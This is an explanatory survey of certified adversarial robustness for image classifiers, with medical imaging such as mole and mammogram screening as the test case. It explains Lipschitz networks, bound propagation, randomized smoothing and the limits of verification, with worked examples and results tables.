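# Limits of certified adversarial robustness for high-stakes classifiers, with medical imaging as the test case

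## What does it mean to certify a classifier's robustness?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs of moles into "benign" and "malignant". A robustness certificate is a proof, for one input, that no change below a stated size can alter the classifier's answer. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the subject to two groups who independently found in the early 2010s that trained classifiers can fail after changes too small for a person to notice. Medical imaging is a demanding test of such proofs because a missed tumour and a false alarm are very different mistakes.

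Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues give a clear example of the failure in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019). Their neural network classified a photograph of a benign mole as benign with more than 99% confidence. The researchers then added a faint pattern, computed for that network and that photograph, which changed no pixel by more than a tiny amount. The two photographs look the same to a person, but the network classified the second as malignant with 100% confidence.

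This kind of small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier err, is called an adversarial perturbation. The pattern on the mole looks like static, but random static would almost never have the same effect. The concept also applies when there is no attacker. Brau and colleagues treat an adversarial perturbation as the worst case of ordinary noise, and the mathematics is the same whatever the cause.

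The mole came from a larger experiment in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), in which Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues built classifiers for melanoma, diabetic eye disease and collapsed lung, with accuracies of 87.6%, 91.0% and 94.9%. Under attack, all three fell to 0%. When the researchers had no access to the target network and computed the perturbations on a separately trained copy, accuracy still fell to 37.9%, 0.01% and 15.1%. The weakness has not gone away. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), an invisible perturbation of magnitude 0.01 is enough to make a network misread a CT image.

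### Radius, certificate and four kinds of accuracy

Whether a change to an image counts as small depends on how it is measured. A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change, and the radius, written ε, is the largest change under consideration. Most papers use either the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, or the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). On a brightness scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, brightening every pixel of a 224 by 224 grey image by 0.02 is a change of 0.02 in ℓ∞ and 0.02 × 224 = 4.48 in ℓ2. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1 in both. A radius is therefore meaningless without its norm, and radii in different norms cannot be compared directly.

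A classifier f is robust at an input x, for radius ε, if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, meaning that its prediction is the same throughout the ball of radius ε around x. A certificate is a radius for which this has been proved. A proof method is sound if it never certifies a ball containing an input that f classifies differently from x, and complete if it also finds a counterexample whenever one exists. Most practical methods are sound but incomplete, so a missing certificate may mean that f is not robust at that radius or only that the method could not prove that it is.

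The easiest case is a linear classifier, which computes a score w·x + b and predicts a class from its sign. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) gives its exact certified radius in ℓ2 as |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, the distance from the input to the boundary between the classes. If the score is 0.05 and the weight vector w has length 5, the radius is 0.01. This guarantee is exact but of little use, since a change barely larger than 0.01 can flip the answer. Conversely, a network trained on heavily distorted copies of its images may be very hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. Brau and colleagues conclude that robustness and certifiability are logically independent, which is easy to forget when a paper reports only one of them.

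To evaluate a classifier as a whole, researchers fix a norm and a radius and count images in a test set. The numbers below are an invented example for a test set of 1,000 mole photographs.

| Measure | A photograph counts if | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | the answer on the unaltered photograph is correct | 900 |
| Empirical robust accuracy | the answer is correct and survives every attack that the testers tried | 700 |
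| Robust accuracy | the answer is correct and survives every perturbation within the radius | 600 |
| Certified accuracy | the answer is correct and a proof covers the whole radius | 450 |

The order of the last three rows never changes. A photograph with a sound proof is robust, so certified accuracy is at most robust accuracy. A robust photograph survives any attack, including the ones the testers ran, so robust accuracy is at most the empirical figure. When a program estimates certificates by sampling, they hold only with a stated confidence, and so does the lower bound. In practice, testers don't know that 600 photographs are robust, only that the number is between 450 and 700.

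The upper bound on robust accuracy deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because it depends on the attacks available at the time of the test, as Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a diagnostic network whose accuracy on 150 images falls from 89.3% to 62.0% under a simple gradient attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.021. Finlayson and Kohane's 2018 attack, which took twenty steps at a radius of 0.02, reduced accuracy to zero. The networks and images differ, so the two results are not directly comparable, but 62.0% is still only an upper bound on the first network's robust accuracy, since further attacks could lower it but not raise it.

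### Stable answers and correct answers

A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer is stable, but not that it is correct. If a network classifies a melanoma as benign by a wide margin, the certificate guarantees that it will classify every photograph in the ball as benign. Certifying correctness would require the true diagnosis, and anyone who had that wouldn't need the classifier. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but computing it requires labeled test images, and a clinic has no label for a new patient.

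In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) object that papers tend to present a certificate as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A certificate actually bounds the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently, and the certified input may itself be adversarial. A tampered image can therefore carry a certificate just as a clean one can. They fear that users will take the word "certified" to mean protected and drop their other safeguards.

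The warning is fair, but a certificate still offers some protection. Suppose a hospital receives an altered image and the program certifies its answer for radius ε. If the alteration was no larger than ε, the original image also lies inside the certified ball, so the classifier would have given it the same answer. If the alteration did change the answer, the altered image must lie further from the original than the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues accept this for attackers known to stay within the bound. But a hospital cannot determine from the certificate how far an image has been altered, and even a slight rotation may fall outside the bound. Mangal and colleagues, who defend certification, treat resistance to small norm-bounded changes as a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses, which seems about right.

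### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Medicine grades a test with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. Prevalence is the share of diseased cases among everyone examined. Accuracy follows from the three:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity.

When a disease is rare, certified accuracy depends almost entirely on the healthy cases. Consider a screening programme with 100,000 people and a prevalence of 0.5%, so 500 are diseased and 99,500 are healthy. A classifier that answers "healthy" for every image is right 99,500 times. Because its answer never changes, every image has a valid certificate at every radius. Its certified accuracy is therefore 99.5% at any radius, higher than any real system could realistically achieve, yet it misses all 500 patients. The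 failure is clear when the results are split by class, because certified specificity (certified accuracy on the healthy cases alone) is 100% but certified sensitivity (the same on the diseased cases alone) is 0%.

The prevalence in this example is realistic. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, standard reading found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. True prevalence must be a little higher, since radiologists miss some cancers. Giving every image the same answer is less effective when the data are less lopsided, but it can still score well. On the skin-lesion test set in *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, answering "NV", the code for an ordinary mole, to every image scores 60.1%.

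Training can drift towards the constant classifier, even though nobody would choose to deploy it. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, study a score that averages the certified radius over a class, counting the radius as negative where the answer is wrong. For a single class, the constant classifier achieves the highest possible score. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) proves a similar result for a model where the features of both classes have heavy tails (extreme values are fairly common). If one class outnumbers the other by a large enough factor, the most accurate classifier answers "negative" to everything, and so does the most accurate robust one. Since this happens with or without robustness, the problem there comes from using plain accuracy as the goal.

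Some papers correct for this. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) adjusts each certified method until its accuracy on the two classes is about equal, then compares the methods. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, recommends balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, over plain accuracy for unbalanced data, but notes that researchers still use plain accuracy at low prevalence. The constant classifier has a balanced accuracy of only 50%. But a balanced accuracy of 75% could mean that a test catches every patient or that it misses half of them, so for high-stakes use, certified sensitivity and certified specificity have to be reported separately.

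### Three problems under the name of label noise

All of these measures compare an answer with a label, and medical labels are unreliable. The term "label noise" covers three largely unrelated problems.

Sometimes the input does not determine the class. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, show a photograph of what looks like a cat but might be a dog seen from behind, and the image lacks the detail needed to tell. Finlayson and Kohane note that even specialist radiologists disagree on well-defined tasks, and for many photographs of moles nobody can say for certain whether the mole is cancerous. This ambiguity lies more in the photograph than in the mole, since a biopsy of the same mole may leave no doubt.

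Errors in training labels are different, because someone may have assigned the wrong class to a perfectly clear image. A classifier trained on such labels may learn the wrong answer, but cleaner labels or a better learning method could in principle recover the right one.

Errors in test labels distort a classifier's measured performance without affecting the classifier itself, and the distortion can be large when the disease is rare. In the earlier screening programme, if clerks mislabel 0.5% of the healthy cases as diseased, they add about 498 false patients to the 500 real ones. A perfect classifier correctly clears the false patients, but the testers count each of those answers as a miss, so measured sensitivity is about 50%.

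Of the three, only ambiguity limits what a perfect learner could achieve. The Bayes error measures this ambiguity as the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a given problem. The unavoidable risk of error on an input is one minus the probability of its most likely class, and the Bayes error is the average of this risk over all inputs.

Suppose that among 1,000 mole photographs, 700 are plainly benign, 100 are plainly malignant, and 200 are borderline and indistinguishable from one another. Of the borderline moles, 140 are benign and 60 are malignant. The most accurate classifier answers "benign" for all 200 and is wrong on 60, so the Bayes error is 6% and the highest possible accuracy is 94%. But this classifier detects only 100 of the 160 cancers, a sensitivity of 62.5%, so a doctor would not want it. Flagging every borderline case raises sensitivity to 100% and lowers accuracy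 to 86%.

### Limits of the data and limits of the method

The two invented examples can be combined by running the classifier with 900 correct answers and 450 certified ones on these 1,000 photographs. The other 550 answers are uncertified for several reasons. Up to 150 of them, the difference between 450 and the true robust figure of 600, are robust, but the proof was too weak to certify them. A better network or training procedure might make more answers robust. Losses that a better proof, network or training procedure could recover are limits of the method.

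Nobody can certify a correct classification for sixty of the photographs, at any radius, because the images do not contain the information needed to classify them. Better certification methods cannot overcome this limit of the data. A shortage of training images is also a limit of the data, but collecting more images can ease it.

The gap between 600 and 940 may be partly unavoidable, because requiring a stable answer throughout a ball around each image may itself rule out some correct answers. Mangal and colleagues argue that if images with different labels lie far enough apart, a classifier can in theory be accurate, robust and efficiently certifiable at once. They attribute today's losses to current methods rather than to the robustness requirement itself. Zhang and Sun assume that classes overlap and derive an upper limit on certified accuracy that applies to every method.

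## How is a certificate computed, and how accurate are certified classifiers today?

Methods lose different amounts of certified accuracy depending on how they build their proofs. Nearly all certificates for image classifiers come from three families of methods. Lipschitz-bounded networks limit how fast their scores can change as the image changes. Bound propagation tracks the range of values each neuron can take. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote.

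### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A neural network computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves its list of scores by more than L × d. When the margin is large and L is small, a small change to the input cannot change which class scores highest.

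The radius takes only a few lines to derive. Measure all distances in ℓ2, and suppose that class A has the top score s_A and its closest rival B has score s_B. A perturbation δ moves the scores by at most m = L‖δ‖. The quickest way to close the gap is to lower s_A and raise s_B by equal amounts. The squares of those two amounts cannot add up to more than m², so each is at most m/√2, and the gap shrinks by at most √2 × m. The answer therefore stays the same as long as √2 × L‖δ‖ is smaller than the margin, which gives a certified radius of

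R = (s_A − s_B) / (√2 × L).

Brau and colleagues give the rule for every ℓp norm. In ℓ∞, the factor √2 becomes 2 because both scores can change by the full amount.

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a mole a score of 2.1 for "benign" and 0.7 for "malignant". The margin is 1.4, so with L = 1 the certified radius is 1.4/1.414, or about 0.99.

*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) notes that computing L exactly is NP-hard, which in practice rules it out for large networks. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper bound and takes little computation, but the bound grows very fast. Twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325, and the radius for the same mole falls to 0.0003. The certificate is still valid, but its radius is too small to be useful, at less than a tenth of one brightness step (out of 255) in a single pixel.

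Rescaling the scores after training does not increase the certified radius. Dividing every score by 1,000 divides both L and the margin by 1,000, and Chiron and colleagues show that this leaves the radius unchanged. The limit on L has to apply during training, and a tight limit lowers accuracy because the network can no longer fit sharp transitions between classes.

Most designers give every layer a constant of 1, so that the product is also 1. They often use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length, so the signal does not shrink as it passes through the layers. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this idea to two billion parameters, while most earlier systems had at most 32 million. Its training procedure moves each matrix directly along the set of orthogonal matrices, which takes less computation than rebuilding an orthogonal matrix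 from unconstrained numbers at every step.

LipNeXt also replaces the convolution, the operation that most image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels. The paper proves that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its features by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices for mixing.

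### Bound propagation and certified training

Bound propagation starts from the set of allowed inputs and computes what each layer can produce. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, stores a lowest and a highest value for every neuron.

A toy network takes two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, as input and has two neurons, h₁ and h₂. Each neuron applies a ReLU, max(0, ·), which replaces negative values with zero. The network outputs "benign" if its score s is positive. The table shows the calculation for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1.

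| Quantity | Unaltered | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) | 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 |
| h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 0.2 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.0 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 1.2 − 0.0 − 0.5 = 0.7 |

The range for s includes negative numbers, so the method issues no certificate, even though the answer is robust. For every input in this set, x₁ cancels and s equals 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. The interval calculation gives too wide a range because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.7, and one pixel cannot have both values. For this input, the method can certify any radius below 0.075, while the true limit is 0.15. In a deep network, the error compounds from layer to layer.

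Convex relaxations carry linear expressions in the inputs through the network instead of bare numbers, so x₁ would cancel and the bounds would be tighter. Cullen and colleagues describe convex relaxation as usually tighter than interval propagation but less general, and add that until very recently both worked on few kinds of network beyond those built from ReLUs. Complete verifiers find the exact answer using a technique called branch and bound. They split the problem at each ReLU into the case where its input is negative and the case where it is positive, bound each case separately, and keep splitting until every case is settled. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

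Neither approach works well on a network with ordinary training. Certified training therefore uses the proof method during training. At each step, the program computes the worst score that the intervals allow and penalises the network for it, so the network learns weights that keep the intervals narrow. Surprisingly, loose intervals work better here than tighter relaxations. According to earlier work cited in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), this is because tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and hard to optimise.

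Intervals alone exaggerate the danger, however, and the network gives up accuracy to guard against perturbations that do not exist. Recent methods mix two estimates of the worst-case loss:

loss = (1 − α) × loss under an actual attack + α × loss under the interval bound.

The attack may miss the worst perturbation, so its loss underestimates the worst-case loss, while the interval loss overestimates it. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two losses. As Melis and colleagues lower α, standard accuracy rises, and certified accuracy also rises at first but then collapses.

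The latest gains come from training one network to imitate another, called the teacher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains the teacher on attacked images, then trains a second network to imitate the teacher's internal features while keeping its own intervals narrow. AD-CERT, a method from Melis and colleagues, trains the second network to imitate the teacher's output probabilities instead.

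In De Palma's comparison of a teacher and a student classifier, the teacher was slightly more robust to attack but much harder to certify. He used CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The teacher classified 88.2% of images correctly without an attack and 73.3% under AutoAttack, a widely used suite of attacks. On the first 500 test images, a branch-and-bound verifier with up to 600 seconds per image could certify only 1.2% of the teacher's answers. The student's accuracy was lower, at 81.6% without an attack and 70.7% under attack, but its certified accuracy on those 500 images was 64.4%.

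### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's inner workings. It wraps an existing classifier, called the base classifier, in the following procedure.

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and run the base classifier on a small batch of such noisy copies.
2. Take the most frequent answer, A, as the candidate.
3. Run a larger, fresh batch, count the votes for A, and compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, the true probability that the base classifier answers A on a noisy copy.
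4. If the bound exceeds 1/2, answer A and issue a certificate. Otherwise abstain.

The certificate rests on a theorem that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Let p_B be the probability of the most likely class other than A. The vote then favours A throughout the ℓ2 ball of radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

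In the theorem's proof, the noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the image x. The region of input space that the base classifier labels A contains a share p_A of this cloud. Altering the image by δ shifts the cloud by δ, which can reduce that share. The proof must bound how much the share can fall for regions of every shape, because it assumes nothing about the base classifier.

The shift makes the cloud denser at points far along the direction of δ and thinner at points far behind, and the change in density depends only on the position along that direction. For a given p_A, the region that loses most is the one that lies as far behind as possible, meaning everything on the near side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. (Statisticians know this step as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.)

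With a flat boundary the problem has only one dimension. The boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of x, since that is where it cuts off a share p_A of the cloud. After the shift, the centre of the cloud is closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so A's share drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) in the worst case. By the mirror-image argument, the rival's share rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). A stays ahead as long as

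Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ,

and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the radius R.

Most programs assume the worst case, p_B = 1 − p_A, instead of estimating p_B. The formula then simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. If the runner-up class were known to have only 5% of the votes, the full formula would give 0.73.

### The cap set by sampling

The program can only estimate p_A from a finite number of votes, which limits the radius even when every vote is for A. If the true probability is p, all n votes are for A with probability pⁿ. If the program is allowed an error probability of 0.001, the lower bound on p_A after n unanimous votes is the value of p at which pⁿ = 0.001, which is 0.001^(1/n). Substituting this bound into the radius formula gives the largest radius that n votes can certify.

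| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p_A | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

A million votes would raise the cap only to about 4.35σ.

Published results show the cap. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, certified CIFAR-10 classifiers with 10,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.001. With σ = 0.25, the largest certifiable radius is 0.80, and certified accuracy is 35.3% at radius 0.75 and zero at radius 1. With σ = 0.5, the cap is 1.60, and certified accuracy falls from 11.2% at radius 1.5 to zero at 1.75.

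Adding more noise raises the largest radius that can be certified, but it also obscures the image. At σ = 1, only 48.0% of the CIFAR-10 images are classified correctly with a certificate of any radius, compared with 86.6% at σ = 0.25.

Those classifiers already use diffusion-denoised smoothing, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023). A diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, cleans each noisy copy in a single step before an ordinary classifier labels it. Smoothing treats the denoiser and classifier together as a black box, so both can be off-the-shelf models. More denoising steps may not help, since *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that they add variance and systematically lower clean accuracy.

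Sun and colleagues' method, Dual Randomized Smoothing, picks the noise level σ separately for each image, because some images tolerate much more noise than others. An attacker could exploit this by altering the image so that the program picks a different σ. To prevent that, the method also smooths the network that chooses σ, which yields a radius within which the choice cannot change. The final certified radius is the smaller of that radius and the usual one.

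### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

*Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) recommends always reading certified accuracy together with standard accuracy, to guard against the constant classifier. The tables below give both for some of the strongest recent classifiers. For smoothed classifiers, the standard accuracy is the certified accuracy at radius zero, which leaves out images where the program abstains. Sun and colleagues measured the results for diffusion-denoised smoothing with a fixed σ.

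On CIFAR-10:

| Norm and radius | Method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | 79.2% | 65.1% | none |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | 53.7% | 35.8% | none |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet, listed by Melis and colleagues | 54.8% | 40.4% | none |
| ℓ2, 0.14 | LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | 85.0% | 73.2% | none |
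| ℓ2, 0.14 | LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 81.7% | generated images |
| ℓ2, 0.42 | LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 55.8% | generated images |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | Diffusion-denoised smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | pre-trained classifier |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | Dual Randomized Smoothing, Sun and colleagues | 70.5% | 45.3% | pre-trained classifier |
| ℓ2, 1.0 | Diffusion-denoised smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 28.6% | pre-trained classifier |
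| ℓ2, 1.0 | Dual Randomized Smoothing, Sun and colleagues | 70.5% | 24.7% | pre-trained classifier |

On ImageNet, a much harder benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Norm and radius | Method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 1/255, images reduced to 64 by 64 | CC-Dist, De Palma | 28.6% | 14.1% | none |
| ℓ2, 0.14 | LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | 57.0% | 41.2% | none |
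| ℓ2, 1.0 | LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | 22.4% | none |
| ℓ2, 1.0 | Diffusion-denoised smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% | pre-trained classifier |
| ℓ2, 1.0 | Dual Randomized Smoothing, Sun and colleagues | 74.0% | 48.0% | pre-trained classifier |
| ℓ2, 2.0 | Diffusion-denoised smoothing, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 24.0% | pre-trained classifier |

These radii are small. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour photograph, a change of ℓ2 length 1 alters each colour value by about two thirds of one brightness step out of 255. Against changes of that size, the best classifier in the table certifies a correct answer for about half of the ImageNet pictures. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* reports a standard accuracy of 88.6% for the same kind of classifier on its own, without the noise, so smoothing at σ = 0.5 lowers accuracy by about 14 points before any radius is required.

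For ordinary ReLU networks, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has almost stopped improving at the larger ℓ∞ radius, 8/255. Plain interval training reaches 35.3%, and AD-CERT, which adds a teacher and a mixed loss, reaches 35.8%. SortNet, a Lipschitz-bounded design, reaches 40.4%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius. He also notes that networks like SortNet improve further with generated training images, so 40.4% is probably not the highest result so far.

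The ℓ2 results are harder to rank because the classifiers differ in training data as well as method. At radius 1 on ImageNet, diffusion-denoised smoothing has a certified accuracy of 52.4%, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt, but LipNeXt was trained on ImageNet alone, while the smoothed classifier started from a large pre-trained network. Extra data also help Lipschitz networks. When Hu and colleagues added generated images to the CIFAR-10 training set, the certified accuracy of the same 256-million-parameter network at radius 0.14 rose from 73.2% to 79.2%. The 81.7% in the table comes from a network twice that size.

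The two families perform similarly on CIFAR-10. Smoothing reaches 57.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, slightly more than LipNeXt reaches at the smaller radius of 0.42. LipNeXt's standard accuracy is six points higher, and its certificates hold with certainty, whereas smoothing's hold with a stated level of confidence.

Dual Randomized Smoothing reports relative gains of 15.6% to 20.0% at medium radii on CIFAR-10 over an earlier method that also adapts the noise to the image. In these tables, however, a fixed σ of 0.5 beats the dual method at every CIFAR-10 radius listed up to 1.25 and every ImageNet radius up to 1.5. The dual method does better only where the fixed classifier reaches its sampling cap, and at radius 2 on ImageNet a fixed σ of 1 does better still, with 24.0% against 17.0%. The dual method's advantage is that one classifier covers the whole range of radii, which helps only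 users who cannot say in advance which radius matters.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so changing each by at most 2/255 gives a total ℓ2 change of at most √3,072 × 2/255, or about 0.43. Every certificate for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore also covers an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. This means the smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy of at least 57.0% at that ℓ∞ radius, about eight points below AD-CERT, which was trained for that norm.

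### What a certificate costs at prediction time

A Lipschitz-bounded network takes the least computation to certify. It classifies the image in a single pass, and the certificate adds only one subtraction and one division. The pass itself still takes nontrivial computation in a two-billion-parameter network.

Interval propagation is also quick, since it computes two numbers per neuron instead of the one in an ordinary pass. The accuracies in the tables, however, come from branch and bound, which De Palma stopped after 600 seconds per image. Allowing more time is not enough to certify a network that wasn't trained for certification. Melis and colleagues allowed their verifier 1,000 seconds per image on each of their adversarially trained teachers, and it certified none of the first ten images.

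With smoothing, a prediction without a certificate typically takes a vote of about 100 passes through the classifier, while a certificate takes thousands. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) report in *RRISE* that Cohen and colleagues drew up to 100,000 samples per ImageNet image, at about 110 seconds per image on a 2018 graphics card, which comes to more than 1,500 hours for the 50,000 validation images. Sun and colleagues used a newer card, 10,000 samples and the small CIFAR-10 images, and needed 14 seconds per image for standard smoothing and 23 seconds for the dual method. Such delays rule smoothing out for a self-driving car, but a hospital that reads its mammograms overnight could accept them.

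Several researchers have tried to reduce the sampling. Adaptive schemes stop early when more samples would change little, but in Park and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, two of them still used about 5,900 and 7,300 passes per image, down from 10,000. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula, and its method runs on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. However, the formula relies on a linear approximation of the network around each image.

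Park and colleagues' method, RRISE, removes sampling at prediction time. They run the full vote on the training images in advance and train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image. Because the surrogate's predictions are sometimes too high, they compare its predictions on held-out images with lower bounds from real votes and choose an offset large enough to cover the excess in most cases. For a new image, the program subtracts the offset from the predicted share and puts the result into the usual formula. If the surrogate predicts 0.90 and the offset is 0.10, then with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.80), or 0.21.

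The surrogate needs only one pass per image and loses very little certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it certifies a correct answer at some positive radius for 70.3% of images, compared with 70.9% using 10,000 real votes. On three other benchmarks, the gap is at most 0.84 percentage points. Preparing the surrogate takes a lot of computation, so the method uses less in total than full sampling only after roughly 50,000 to 100,000 images.

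The guarantee is much weaker, though. Park and colleagues' main results hold at 75% confidence, so up to a quarter of the lower bounds may be wrong, whereas Sun and colleagues allow one in a thousand. Park and colleagues also test stricter settings, up to 99%, but the guarantee has a second weakness at every setting. In standard smoothing, the program draws noise after the image arrives, so the stated confidence holds for every image, including one chosen by an attacker. RRISE's confidence is an average over images from the same source as the calibration set, and an attacker's image does not come from that source.

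The certified ball applies to the smoothed classifier, while the hospital would be running the surrogate. If someone alters an image within the ball, the smoothed classifier would still give the same answer, but there is no proof that the surrogate would. RRISE is a good way to estimate certified radii quickly on ordinary images, but protection against deliberate tampering still requires running the smoothed classifier's vote.

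## Which limits belong to the certification methods rather than to the data?

De Palma's teacher network withstood strong attacks on most images, but a verifier could certify almost none of its answers. Even a much better attack is unlikely to change nearly all of the answers that survived, so most of the difference between the two results probably comes from the proof method. Exact proofs take too long, fast proofs are imprecise, and randomized smoothing certifies smaller changes per pixel as images get larger.

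### Exact verification is NP-complete

Branch and bound splits the problem into cases according to which ReLUs output zero. In each case the network is a linear function, which is easy to check over a box of inputs, but a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that probably no method can verify every ReLU network quickly. As Brau and colleagues explain, the proof turns a logical formula into a ReLU network that has a counterexample exactly when some assignment of true and false values satisfies the formula. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The Reluplex program could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons and only five inputs.

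NP-completeness concerns the worst case, however, and a designer does not have to use a worst-case network. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) ran an exact solver with a one-hour limit on small networks that classify handwritten digits. The solver finished within the limit on networks with certified training, but left many images undecided on networks of the same size with ordinary or adversarial training.

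### The convex relaxation barrier

Fast verifiers replace each ReLU with a simpler region that contains its graph. If the input to a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, the graph is a bent line from (−1, 0) through (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the smallest convex region around it is the triangle with those corners. At input 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.5. The verifier has to account for all these impossible values, and the errors add up over many neurons.

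Salman and colleagues proved that a large family of fast verifiers, including essentially all those then based on linear programming, cannot do better than the triangle relaxation applied to every neuron. Several groups had tried reformulating the problem in its dual form, but that approach has the same limit. To measure the effect of this limit, the researchers solved the triangle relaxation to optimality, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives some of their error rates as accuracies, for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

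| Training | ℓ∞ radius | Correct under attack | Certified, exact solver | Certified, optimal relaxation | Certified, fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.6% | 51.3% | 34.3% | 24.2% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 84.1% | 65.6% | 38.4% | 28.7% |
| Certified training | 0.1 | 86.6% | 85.6% | 82.8% | 81.7% |

For the network trained on attacked images, the exact solver proved at least 65.6% of the answers correct and robust, even though it ran out of time on others. The best possible relaxation therefore failed to prove at least 27 percentage points of provable answers, compared with less than three for the network with certified training.

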